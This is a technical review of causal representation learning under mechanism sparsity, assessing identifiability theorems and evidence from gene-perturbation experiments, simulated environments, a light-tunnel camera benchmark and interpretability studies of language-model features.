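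Training could use this count by letting the edge masks depend on the current state, so the model learns a separate graph for each situation. The calculation is not a theorem, though. The derivative argument works at individual states, so it could separate the robots when they are apart. A complete proof would also have to show that the model still separates them when they touch, and that no wrong model can lower its average count by activating edges in different situations.

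*Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* also recovers graphs that depend on the state, but without assuming sparsity. It compares two environments in which a continuous-time system follows the same laws of motion but is subject to different amounts of random disturbance. For example, wind might double the variance of the disturbance on one variable and triple it on another. If no two variables have the same ratio of variances between environments, and the disturbances are independent, the latent variables are identifiable up to order, scale and a constant shift. The graph at each state is then identifiable too.

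Working in continuous time also avoids treating the interval between infrequent observations as a single causal step. In a continuous version of the chain, the first variable has no direct edge to the third variable, even though its influence reaches it between any two observations. But the method estimates the disturbances from changes over short intervals, when randomness outweighs systematic motion, so in practice it still needs fast sampling.

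### Latent variables in layers

Weather varies by day, month and season. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) models such data with several layers of latent variables. Each layer influences the one below it within the same step, and only the lowest layer directly produces the observation. Because each layer adds noise, a single observation no longer determines all the latent variables, so there is no invertible decoder.

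The method, CHiLD, uses neighbouring observations instead of an invertible decoder. It needs $2L + 1$ consecutive observations for $L$ layers, so two layers require five. If the earlier and later observations vary enough with the hidden state, the theorem shows that all the layers can be recovered as one block. Sparsity then separates the layers. In the model, a layer has no direct link to the layer above it at the previous step, and these missing links limit how the layers can mix. Finally, conditions like those of TDRL separate the variables within each layer.

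As stated, the joint recovery theorem has a condition that cannot hold with more than one layer. The condition requires any two different latent states to give different distributions of the current observation. But that observation depends only on the lowest layer, so two states that differ only in a higher layer give the same distribution. A condition on several observations at once might repair the theorem. The step that separates the layers also reuses IDOL's variability condition over a two-step window, so it seems to need a longer memory than the one step in the paper's main illustration.

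### Recovering a variable's role

A weaker goal is to find out each latent variable's role without separating every variable. *Where Latents Belong and How They Flow* (Li, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) uses the example of a meeting, where the observations are participants' remarks and the latent variables are ideas. An idea's role consists of which participants express it, whether earlier ideas influence it, and whether it influences later ones. With three participants, there are 28 possible roles.

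One approach limits the number of active variables instead of the number of temporal edges. The learned model must have no more variables that are influenced by the past than the true model, and no more that pass influence on. The observations must also come in known groups, such as participants, and the learned model must have no more links between groups and latent variables than the true one.

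Sparsity works much as it does in the original proof. A true variable that passes influence on cannot depend on a learned coordinate that passes none on. But this argument doesn't distinguish two variables with the same role, so they may stay mixed. Li, Zhang and Zheng also describe a 2025 result that allows the set of active variables to change over time, but doesn't distinguish between receiving influence, passing it on and appearing in the observations.

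The proof for outgoing influence requires a variability condition. With the current state held fixed, the matrix of second derivatives must change in enough ways as the next state varies. For Gaussian variables with constant noise variance, a common case, this matrix doesn't depend on the next state. The condition therefore fails whenever the graph has more than one edge, so this part of the theorem doesn't apply to the Gaussian systems in most of the earlier simulations.

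## Are the mechanisms of real systems sparse enough?

Lachapelle and colleagues demonstrate their method on synthetic data with graphs they chose. Evidence from real systems is more mixed. Sometimes people know how a system works and can see that its graph is sparse. This shows that the assumption can hold, but not that a program could use it to find the variables. More often, the evidence is that a sparse model predicts new conditions better than a dense one. This is encouraging but indirect, because a model that mixes the true variables together can also predict well. The only direct test of disentanglement is to compare the learned variables with independently measured quantities, which few real datasets include.

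### How many genes does one perturbation change?

Biology experiments provide many real actions. In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers switch a chosen gene off or on in each of many cells, then count the RNA molecules each cell has made from thousands of genes. The perturbation is the action and the RNA counts are the observation. The latent variables are biological processes, often called gene programs, that raise or lower the activity of many genes together. Researchers do not observe the programs or know in advance which ones a perturbation affects.

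Most pairs of genes show no measurable influence on each other. Aguirre, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Gene regulatory network structure informs the distribution of perturbation effects*, analyzed 5,247 perturbations from a genome-wide experiment on a human cell line. Only 41% of the perturbations had a measurable effect on the cells. Perturbing one gene changed the other in 3.1% of all ordered pairs, an average of about 165 affected genes per perturbation, though some perturbations affect far more than others.

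Moonen, Claringbould and colleagues (2026), in *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function*, found fewer changes in human T cells, an average of 13 genes per perturbation. Only 12% of perturbations changed more than ten genes. These counts depend on the statistical test and the number of cells as well as the biology. *Transcriptome-wide analysis of differential expression in perturbation atlases* shows that standard analyses miss many real effects.

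Mechanism sparsity concerns latent variables, not genes. A perturbation that changes 500 genes might act on a single program that controls all of them, while one that changes ten genes might act on ten programs.

A perturbation can also change many programs by altering just one mechanism. Suppose three programs form a chain in which, at each step, every program keeps half its value, the second also gains half the value of the first, and the third gains half that of the second. A perturbation adds 1 to the first program at every step. After one step only the first program has changed, but in the long run all three settle 2 higher than before. Someone who measures the cells then finds three action edges instead of one.

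The late measurements still leave some useful gaps in the action graph, because perturbing the third program never affects the first. But if the third program also influences the first, every perturbation eventually changes all three, so the action graph is full and the rule for action graphs permits any mixing. Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues raise the same concern about real cells in *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022), since many experiments measure cells hours or days after the perturbation, when feedback may have spread its effects to other pathways.

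Most effects in gene networks seem to be indirect. Aguirre and colleagues simulated 1,920 gene networks, and 98.5% of the effects above a small threshold passed through at least one other gene. In the T-cell experiment, Moonen and colleagues started with 41 genes regulated by DNA regions linked to immune diseases. Perturbing these genes changed 815 others, and the effects of perturbing those extended the network to 56% of all the genes tested. A network with few direct links can therefore still spread disturbances widely.

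Measurements at several times could help separate direct effects from indirect ones. But sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers can only compare different cells at different times, whereas the temporal theory assumes we can follow one system over time.

Many perturbations also seem to trigger the same general stress response. Moonen and colleagues found that heat-shock genes and genes of the p53 pathway, which responds to damage, were among those that changed most often. If stress is a latent variable, nearly every action affects it, including most actions that affect another program, so the rule for action graphs allows some mixing between the two. The earlier argument from independence would exclude this mixing only if stress and the other programs vary independently among cells with the same perturbation, which seems unlikely in a living cell.

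### Sparse models of perturbed cells

Lopez and colleagues adapted the 2022 version of the sparsity method to single cells. In their model, sVAE+, each perturbation has a mask with one entry per latent variable. The perturbation shifts the mean of each variable whose entry is 1, while the others keep their usual distribution, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The model favors masks with few ones. A neural network turns the latent variables into expected gene frequencies, and a negative binomial distribution represents the noise in the RNA counts.

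The first dataset measured 3,000 genes in 96,221 cells across 212 perturbations, each affecting one or two genes. Lopez and colleagues held out the 30 perturbations with the largest effects and trained on the rest. They then froze the decoder and fitted only the latent distribution for each held-out perturbation. The table gives the average negative log probability per cell (lower is better), or a bound on it for perturbations seen in training.

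| Model | Familiar perturbations | New perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, which ignores the perturbation labels | 717.00 | 776.26 |
| iVAE, which uses the labels without sparsity | 715.69 | 777.87 |
| sVAE, close to the original sparsity method | 715.66 | 776.02 |
| sVAE+ | 716.30 | 775.33 |

On new perturbations, sVAE+ beats the plain VAE by 0.93, which means that it gives a typical cell about 2.5 times the probability. The difference is well above the variation between runs, about 0.13. sVAE+ beats iVAE, its dense counterpart, by 2.54. But iVAE does worse than the plain VAE by 1.61, so more than half of that lead arises because using the labels makes the dense model worse.

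As with the two robots, the score would stay the same if we rotated the latent variables and adjusted the decoder to match. It therefore can't show that the sparse models learn a more causal representation, though Lopez and colleagues take the result as a sign that they do. The fitting step also set no limit on how many latent variables a new perturbation could shift. The test therefore measures how well the decoder transfers to new perturbations but doesn't check whether those perturbations are sparse.

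On a second dataset, with 116,641 cells and 683 perturbations, Lopez and colleagues held out eight biological pathways one at a time, and sVAE+ did best in most cases. They had selected perturbations with large effects, a favorable choice because they also found that sparsity helps less when effects are small. The study that produced the data, *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, counts a perturbation as strong only if it changes at least 50 genes.

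Bereket and Karaletsos (2023), in *Modelling Cellular Perturbations with the Sparse Additive Mechanism Shift Variational Autoencoder*, provide a cleaner comparison between sparse and dense models. Their model, SAMS-VAE, describes the latent state of a cell as

$$z = z_{\text{basal}} + \sum_t d_t\,(e_t \odot m_t).$$

Here $z_{\text{basal}}$ is the cell's state without any perturbation, $d_t$ is 1 if the cell received perturbation $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $e_t$ is the shift that the perturbation causes. Each entry of the mask $m_t$ is 0 or 1, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the perturbation shifts only the variables whose mask entry is 1. The dense version, CPA-VAE, is the same model with every mask entry fixed at 1.

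The experiment used 118,461 cells with 722 perturbations. The average log probability of held-out cells was −1756.27 for the best sparse model and −1756.57 for the best dense one, where higher is better. The difference of 0.30 falls to 0.17 if both models infer their latent variables in the same way, and scores vary by about 0.1 between runs. A better inference procedure raised the dense model's score by 3.57, so inference mattered much more than sparsity.

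Sparsity seemed to matter more for predicting the average change in each gene, but its effect depended on the inference procedure. With one inference procedure, used for both models, the correlation between predicted and observed changes was 0.72 for the best run of the sparse model and 0.57 for the best run of the dense one. With the simplest procedure, it was 0.30 for the sparse model and 0.52 for the dense one. A conditional VAE, which has no masks, reached 0.77, as high as the best sparse model.

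Bereket and Karaletsos also tested the models on pairs of perturbations that had not appeared together in training. The sparse and dense models' results were often within one standard deviation of each other. Overall, the two kinds of model performed about equally well in this comparison on real cells.

The masks contain biological information. Bereket and Karaletsos trained a classifier to predict the known pathway of a perturbed gene from its mask, and it was right 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the masks of sVAE+. This comes closest to checking the latent variables against independent knowledge. But the classifier uses the whole mask, so it could succeed even if each latent variable mixed several programs. A direct test would also need measurements of how active each program was in each cell, whereas the pathway labels describe only the perturbed genes.

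The benefit of a sparsity term can also depend on other parts of the model. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* tests a temporal model without its sparsity term, without a second term that separates responsive latent variables from unresponsive ones, and without both. The full model predicts best, especially for genes that respond to perturbations. The paper attributes this to the two terms working together, not to a separate benefit from each.

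Outperforming another neural network is a weak test in this field. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep learning models with deliberately simple ones, and none of the seven did better. *Systema* found that simple averages of earlier measurements performed about as well as three established methods across ten datasets. According to the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, the question is still open because some newer benchmarks use measures on which large pretrained models do better. None of these comparisons tests sparsity, but they show that a model in this field can predict well without having found the right variables.

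### Environments built to be sparse

In a simulated environment, the designer knows the variables and decides which ones interact. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2022), in *Variational Causal Dynamics*, simulated four particles that move in a plane and attract or repel one another, with an outside force acting on one of them. The learner receives either an image or a linear mixture of the positions. In other versions, a spring is stronger or missing, a particle has a different mass, or a particle can't move along one axis. Lei and colleagues built in the sparsity by designing the system to have a clear causal graph and well-defined changes.

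Lei and colleagues' method, VCD, learns the latent variables together with a sparse graph of influences. For each environment, it also learns a mask that marks the mechanisms that differ from the original ones. In a new environment, it relearns only the marked mechanisms and keeps the rest. Lei and colleagues compared VCD with two versions of RSSM, a world model in which every latent variable can influence every other. One version used a single dynamics model for all environments, and the other used a separate model for each.

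With 2,000 recorded trajectories from each of six environments, VCD predicted about as well from the mixed positions as the separate dense models did, but it did better in a new environment with little data. From a single trajectory of mixed positions, it found the one latent variable whose mechanism had changed, while the dense models overfitted.

This supports the idea that sparse changes allow fast adaptation, at least where the changes really are sparse. But unlike RSSM, VCD both limits the number of influences and gives each variable a separate mechanism that it can reuse, and the comparison doesn't show how much each feature contributes. Some of the changes are also less sparse than they sound. Strengthening a spring alters the force on both of its particles along both axes of the plane, so it can change four of the eight mechanisms for position. Lei and colleagues write that current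 methods can't deal effectively with real-world scenarios.

More realistic graphics, such as those of the CausalVerse benchmark, make the images harder to interpret, but the underlying causes are still simulated. In recordings of real events, the causes are natural, but nobody has a list of the true variables. Klindt and colleagues, for instance, measured how objects move in real videos and found that they mostly move a little and occasionally a lot, which is evidence about the size of changes but not the number of causes.

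Tests on time series have the same limitation. Li and colleagues tested CHiLD, their method for layered latent variables, on eleven benchmarks that score how realistic the generated series are and how well a user can control them. A good score shows that a model can generate convincing data without the links between layers that CHiLD omits, but the real process may still contain those links.

### A light tunnel with known variables

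Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested whether existing methods recover known variables from a real camera's images. They used a tunnel with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotatable polarizing filters in between. The five hidden variables are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The researchers set all five, so they can compare them directly with what a method learns.

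They tested three methods, none of which relies on mechanism sparsity. For each method, they drew the hidden variables from a process that met that method's assumptions. They also built a simulator that produced similar images from the same settings, but without noise. If a method succeeds on the simulated images and fails on the real ones, the likely cause is the way the real apparatus turns settings into images.

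Contrastive causal representation learning, a method that compares data from experiments on each variable, had an MCC of 0.89 on the simulated images and 0.29 on the real ones. The causal graph it learned from the real images also varied greatly across five random starting points. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise, since the method assumes that the same settings always produce the same image.

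CITRIS, which uses sequences and known intervention targets, failed on both real and simulated images. The average $R^2$ between each true variable and the learned variables assigned to it was 0.09 on the real images and 0.12 on the simulated ones. The simulated images have no real camera noise, so that noise can't explain the failure. Gamella and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they suspect that one part of this complicated method failed and disrupted the others.

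The third method looks for variables that two sets of measurements have in common. It recovered the three colors from the images and the light sensors, but not the polarizer angles from the images and the angle sensors. The angle sensors track the angles almost perfectly, so the difficulty was with the images. The images did contain information about the angles, because a network with the same design learned to predict the angles from them when the researchers trained it on the correct values.

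The physics suggests why the angles are hard to find. The two polarizers let through an amount of light proportional to

$$\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2) + \beta_0 ,$$

where $\beta_0$ accounts for a little light that always leaks through. Turning both polarizers by the same angle leaves this brightness unchanged. Only reflections from their frames, visible near the edge of the image, reveal the individual angles. The decoder is therefore invertible, as most of the theory requires, but a network that mainly tries to reproduce the image can gain little by learning the angles separately.

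These failures are relevant to whether a mechanism sparsity method would work on a real camera, but not to whether real mechanisms are sparse, because Gamella and colleagues programmed the causal relations between the hidden variables. The model of Lachapelle and colleagues allows Gaussian noise of constant size, but the noise in the tunnel changes with the polarizer angles, and the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second. Researchers could use the same apparatus for a useful test by giving the lamp and polarizers sparse dynamics and then training a mechanism sparsity method on the images. This would test the method with a real decoder, although the true graph would still be artificial.

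### Reasons to expect sparsity, and reasons to doubt it

The best argument for sparse mechanisms is that many physical influences are local. If each of 100 objects depends only on its own past and the same six neighbours, the graph has 700 of 10,000 possible edges. The assumption of fixed neighbours suits atoms in a crystal or joints in a skeleton. It suits people in a crowd less well, because almost any two of them may meet during a long recording, and the graph includes every influence that is ever active.

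Many actions are also narrow by design. An engineer wires a motor to one joint, and a biologist chooses a molecule that matches one gene. But the target is a physical component, which may not be a latent variable. A gene can take part in several programs, and Lopez and colleagues found that each perturbation in their first dataset affected several latent variables.

Coarse variables make the problem worse. Suppose 100 genes form ten programs of ten genes each, and any gene directly influences any other with a probability of 1%. This network of genes is very sparse. Yet there are 100 possible links from the genes of one program to those of another, so the probability of at least one is

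$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63 .$$

Nearly two thirds of the possible edges between programs are then present. Real gene networks are probably less dense than this at the level of programs, because they are modular, with genes that work together forming groups, as Aguirre and colleagues note. Still, sparse connections among a system's small parts don't guarantee sparse connections among larger groups of them.

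Shared causes are a smaller problem when the model can include them. A latent variable that influences everything, such as the temperature of a room full of machines, adds the same parent to every other variable. The rule for temporal graphs compares sets of parents, so this addition doesn't change the comparisons among the other variables. But the theory requires every latent variable to be visible in a single observation. If the images don't reveal the temperature, it becomes a shared disturbance from outside the model, which the theory rules out.

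Feedback is a more serious problem. In the data that Aguirre and colleagues analyzed, 2.4% of the gene pairs with an effect in at least one direction had effects in both, and longer loops can connect many more genes. Two variables that influence each other can still be recovered separately if each has other distinctive connections. But when measurements are taken late, effects have already spread around the loop, so all its variables respond to the same perturbations.

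### Checking the assumption without the true variables

If we can measure all the relevant variables, we could test the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis directly by estimating each variable's mechanism in two related environments and counting how many differ. The gene studies above instead count the genes whose activity changed. In the chain of three programs, counting the variables that changed would give three, although only one mechanism changed.

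When the variables are hidden, researchers can train models with different limits on the number of edges and compare how well they fit held-out data. If the fit barely worsens as the limit falls from 100 edges to 20, a sparse description is at least adequate. If the fit worsens as soon as any edges are removed, either the system is dense or training has failed to find the right variables.

But the choice of coordinates alone can make a system look sparser. Suppose ten latent variables have linear dynamics and independent Gaussian noise of equal size, and all 100 possible edges are present. The Schur decomposition, which produced the false models in one of the earlier simulations, always gives rotated coordinates with at most 60 edges. A perfect fit with 60 edges is therefore no evidence that such a system is sparse.

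A sparse graph is stronger evidence when there are many more actions than latent variables. If the actions have linear effects on $d$ latent variables, a rotation can always remove $d(d-1)/2$ action edges, however many actions there are. For ten variables, that is 45 edges, which is 45% of the possible action edges with ten actions but less than 1% with 700.

SAMS-VAE has 100 latent variables and 722 perturbations, so rotating the latent variables could remove about 7% of the possible edges. The sparse model fits held-out cells at least as well as the dense one, so if its masks removed a much larger share, that would be evidence of real structure in the cells. This makes the near tie more favorable to sparsity than it first appears.

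However, unused latent variables can make this share misleading. If all 722 perturbations acted on the same ten latent variables, 90% of the edges would be missing, but the graph would not distinguish those ten from one another. It is fairer to count only the variables that some perturbation affects, and to check whether they respond to different sets of perturbations. A useful control would be to train the sparse model on data simulated from the fitted dense model. If the learned graph were equally sparse, the result on the real data would be little evidence that the real mechanisms are sparse.

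Comparing the results of several runs is another partial check. It would have exposed the contrastive method's failure in the light tunnel, where five runs produced very different graphs. But runs can also agree on the wrong variables, and training can find the same coordinates every time even in a dense system.

Predicting the effects of new interventions is a stronger test if the model has to use sparsity to do it. Researchers could train a model on many perturbations, then fit it twice to a few cells with a new one, once with a limit on how many latent variables may shift and once without. If new perturbations shift only a few of the learned variables, the limited version should better predict other cells with the same perturbation, and its advantage should shrink as the number of cells used for fitting grows. Lei and colleagues showed this kind of advantage in simulated particles. Lopez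 and colleagues had suitable data from real cells, but removed the preference for sparsity when they fitted the new perturbations.

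## Can sparse mechanisms identify concepts inside language models?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer encodes the token and its context as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. At any one layer, the activations at successive tokens form a sequence, like the frames of a video. The latent variables are the concepts that the activations represent, such as "legal document" or "inside a quotation". If each concept depends directly on only a few others, mechanism sparsity might help to identify the concepts.

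### Sparse activation and sparse influence

The standard tool for finding such concepts is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It encodes an activation vector $x$ as a longer vector $s$ of features, then rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$s = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\, s + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Here $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error while keeping most features at zero for any given token. People can often recognize what a feature responds to, but doing so for a single activation is much harder.

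As in the earlier example of the player on a grid, sparse activation doesn't imply sparse influence. A feature for opening quotation marks may be active at one token in a hundred and still affect every feature at the tokens that follow. An ordinary SAE treats each token separately, so it doesn't model how features influence each other over time.

### A linear model of concepts

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, add these influences. They assume that the activations are a linear function of the concepts, $x_t = A z_t$, and that each concept follows

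$$z_{t,i} = \sum_{\tau > 0} \sum_j B_{ij,\tau}\, z_{t-\tau,j} + \sum_j M_{ij}\, z_{t,j} + \epsilon_{t,i} .$$

The matrices $B_\tau$ contain the effects of concepts $\tau$ tokens earlier, and $M$ contains the instantaneous effects, which cannot form loops. The noise terms $\epsilon_{t,i}$ are independent of one another.

The main reason to use a linear model is that it needs less computation and memory. Nonlinear methods must compute large matrices of derivatives at every training step, whereas in a linear model $B_\tau$ and $M$ already contain these derivatives. In tests by Song and colleagues, IDOL ran out of memory above 200 variables, and iCITRIS could not handle more than 16.

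The theory applies the IDOL theorem of Li and colleagues to this linear model, with one step of memory. It has the same conditions as before, here for three consecutive tokens:

1. The density of the concepts is smooth and positive everywhere.
2. The past changes the derivatives of the log density in enough ways.
3. No concept has an intimate neighbour.
4. Concepts linked within the same token have different delayed causes (needed only for the causal graph).

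Because the model is linear, the guarantee is slightly stronger than IDOL's: the only ambiguity left in each concept is its order and scale.

Training minimizes

$$\|x_t - \hat x_t\|^2 + \alpha \|\hat\epsilon_t\|_1 + \beta\Big(\sum_\tau \|\hat B_\tau\|_1 + \|\hat M\|_1\Big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The first term measures reconstruction error. The second corresponds to noise with a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to $e^{-|\epsilon|}$, and the third favors small coefficients.

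### Which assumption separates the concepts?

Laplace noise doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. Its log density is $-|\epsilon|$ up to a constant, which has no derivative at zero, so condition 1 fails. Everywhere else the second and third derivatives are zero, so condition 2 fails too. A smoother distribution would not make the theorem apply, because a linear system with one step of memory can't meet condition 2, as the earlier analysis of IDOL showed.

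However, there is a simpler way to identify much of the model. When there is one step of memory and $A$ is invertible, we can use linear regression to predict each activation vector from the previous one. The part that regression can't predict is

$$r_t = A(I - M)^{-1} \epsilon_t ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is a linear mixture of independent noise terms, which independent component analysis can separate if they aren't Gaussian. Song and colleagues themselves chose Laplace noise to avoid the rotations that Gaussian noise allows. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (2026) uses non-Gaussian noise for the same reason.

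This argument does not use sparsity. *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data* proves a related result for linear dynamics without instantaneous effects. The variables are identifiable even through a nonlinear decoder if the noise has a density proportional to $e^{-\lambda|\epsilon|^\alpha}$ with $\alpha < 2$ and the matrix of influences at some lag has full rank.

But independent component analysis recovers $A(I-M)^{-1}$ without separating $A$ from $M$. It therefore finds the variables $u_t = (I-M)z_t$, which have no instantaneous effects and fit the data as well as the true concepts. So in this model an instantaneous relation is never needed to fit the data, and only a preference for sparsity can favor one. Separating the concepts depends mostly on the shape of the noise, but sparsity is needed to determine how they are related within a token.

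The first simulation by Song and colleagues shows how little may separate the two descriptions. The true matrices, and the matrix of delayed effects for $u$, are

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B(I-M)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.52 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.04 & 0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

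The true model has six directed edges, four delayed and two instantaneous. The alternative has seven, all delayed, so counting edges favors the true model by one.

Training, however, penalized the size of the coefficients, with a weight of $10^{-3}$ for $M$ and $10^{-8}$ for $B$, so the penalty is about $4 \times 10^{-4}$ for the true model and $4 \times 10^{-8}$ for the alternative. Song and colleagues report that training recovered both true matrices precisely. The sparsity penalty can't explain this, because it strongly favors the alternative. The starting values or some other detail of training may be the reason.

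In larger simulations, with 128 to 1,024 variables and 50 million samples, the method kept an MCC of about 0.9. This is far beyond what earlier methods could do, but it doesn't show that the method found the instantaneous relations. Each variable here receives half the value of the one before it within the same step. If the variables in $u$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, their correlation with the true variables is about $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$. A model that misses every instantaneous relation could therefore score almost as well.

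### Relations in a real language model

Song and colleagues then trained their method on activations from Pythia-160m, a small open language model, as it processed 50 million tokens of existing text. They included influences from up to 20 tokens back and kept the largest coefficient for each pair of concepts.

Pythia-160m has 768 activations per layer, but most of the examples use 3,072 concepts. A linear map from 3,072 numbers to 768 loses information unless most of the numbers are exactly zero. Song and colleagues rely on most concepts being zero, but condition 1 rules this out because it requires a positive density for every combination of values. The theory could at best cover the version with 768 concepts, which was also the least stable in training.

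One test used texts with an obvious order, such as legal documents that begin with "APPEALS" and end with "AFFIRMED". Song and colleagues found the features for the two words and divided the coefficient between them by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. This score was 19.95 for legal text, 8.63 for XML files and 2.66 for emails. A regression on ordinary SAE features scored 0.54, 0.94 and 0.74, respectively.

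The gap is large, but the score favors a method with a sparsity penalty. Shrinking the unrelated coefficients reduces their standard deviation, which raises the score even if the coefficient of interest stays the same. A regression with an equally strong penalty would be a fairer comparison.

On SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, the method performed about as well as ordinary SAEs. Its reconstruction error was 0.0108, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0097 for two SAEs. These tests don't measure relations between features. The paper's appendix also reports identical scores for a version without delayed relations that was trained on a different language model, Gemma-2-2B.

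The most interesting results are the relations. People inferred each feature's meaning from the tokens on which it was most active.

| From | To | Timing | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official words, such as "senate" | Formal verbs, such as "deny" | Delayed | 0.99 |
| Nationalities, such as "Japanese" | Nouns that follow them, such as "brands" | Delayed | 0.81 |
| Part of a court citation | A longer part of the citation | Same token | 0.23 |
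| Signals of coding format, such as HTML tags | Coding content, such as HTML elements | Same token | 0.16 |
| Month | Full date | Same token | 0.02 |

These pairs make sense, but they need not be causes and effects inside the network. Each layer of a transformer computes its activations from the layer below, at the same token and earlier ones. Changing a feature in layer 8 can therefore affect layer 9 at later tokens. It can affect layer 8 at later tokens only if the model is generating the text, because the change may alter the next word, which then becomes part of the model's input. On existing text, the delayed coefficients describe patterns in the text and in the lower layers, not direct influences between features of the same layer.

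A shared cause could also produce such coefficients. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that high-level variables stay nearly constant throughout a text. One such variable could be the topic of international trade, which would make both nationalities and brands more likely for hundreds of tokens. Unless another feature fully captures the topic, a regression will show one influencing the other. A noun usually follows its adjective within a word or two, so a grammatical relation should be strongest at short delays. But Song and colleagues found that all 20 delays contributed consistently, as we would expect from a shared topic.

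The features also seem to be mixed. In the published examples, feature 2592 stands for places in legal texts, but also for "research", "magazine" and "module". Feature 1856 stands for both technical error messages and volume numbers in court citations. Either these features combine several concepts, or the labels describe particular passages better than they describe the features. Either way, the examples don't show that the method gave each concept its own coordinate.

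### Does the theory support the belief in sparse relations?

Song and colleagues prove that concepts can be recovered under certain assumptions, one of which is that the relations between concepts are sparse. They write that their theory "aligns with and validates" the belief that meaningful concepts in language models have sparse relations, but the theorem can't show this because it assumes sparsity.

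In their experiments, the reported size of the delayed coefficients was 0.0003 without the sparsity penalty and 0.0007 at the chosen penalty. They conclude that relations between concepts are inherently sparse. However, the size of the coefficients doesn't measure how many there are. If 0.0003 is an average over all pairs, each of the 3,072 concepts could have a single cause with a coefficient of about 0.9, or 3,072 causes with coefficients of 0.0003.

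*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses shuffled tokens as a control and finds that the signal of an SAE feature fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. Earlier features also help to reconstruct later activations, and this benefit disappears after training on shuffled data. So features carry information over time, but these results don't show whether each feature depends on only a few others.

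### Direct measurements of influence

Better evidence comes from measuring how a change in one feature affects another. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured this in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. They trained one SAE on the MLP's inputs and another on its outputs, penalizing the derivatives of the output features with respect to the input features.

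Their setup also shows why sparse activation can be mistaken for sparse influence. With about 32,000 features on each side, there are about a billion input-output pairs, but if only 32 features are active on each side, at most $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ derivatives can be nonzero for a given token. This limit holds even if every active input affects every active output. Farnik and colleagues therefore measured how many of those 1,024 derivatives were large.

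The penalty greatly reduced this number and made reconstruction only slightly worse. The derivatives were also sparser in trained language models than in copies with random weights, whether or not the SAEs had the penalty. So training seems to produce some sparse structure. Ordinary SAEs found relatively little of it, so features with sparse activations don't necessarily have sparse influences.

A derivative describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also made large ones. They reduced an input feature by 1, when its typical active value was 2.5. For 97.7% of the pairs, the derivative almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature. This tests influence but not identifiability, since another set of features might have equally sparse influences.

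This sparsity also holds only when each token is considered separately. The relevant pairs can differ from one token to the next, so a graph of every influence that is ever active may be dense. The measurements concern steps of computation within a network rather than steps in time, because an MLP doesn't pass information between tokens.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained transformers on Python code with most weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit, a set of connected components, that could perform the task. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

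One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer detects the opening mark and its type, and a later layer copies the type to the token where the string ends. This influence across tokens uses only nine connections. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections, so most of them serve other purposes. Gao and colleagues checked the circuits for their set of tasks by fixing components at their average values. The models still worked when everything outside the circuit was fixed, and did much worse when only the circuit was fixed.

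*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain many of the nonzero weights in these models individually, far more often than in ordinary models. But because the sparsity is imposed, these models show that a network can model code with few direct influences, not that ordinary language models work this way. The restriction also makes the models less capable for their size, and Gao and colleagues have had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

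### What would count as success

Nobody can compute an MCC for a real language model, because there are no ground-truth concepts to compare with. But researchers can rerun the model as often as they like and change any number inside it, which they can't do with a living cell.

A basic test is whether independent training runs find the same relations as well as the same features. With 3,072 concepts, there are about 9.4 million possible delayed relations. Two unrelated lists of the 100 strongest relations would share about 0.001 on average, so even ten in common would be far more than expected by chance. Song and colleagues trained with three random seeds but don't report this comparison. Agreement alone would not show that the runs had recovered $z$, since they might all learn $u$ instead.

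A harder test is to predict the effects of interventions. For the delayed relations, researchers could strengthen the "Japanese" feature while the model writes, then check whether the features that $B$ links to it become more active by about the predicted amount over the next 20 tokens. Unlinked features that are just as common in similar texts should change much less. If a shared subject explains the relation between the features for nationalities and nouns, strengthening the first should have little effect on the second.

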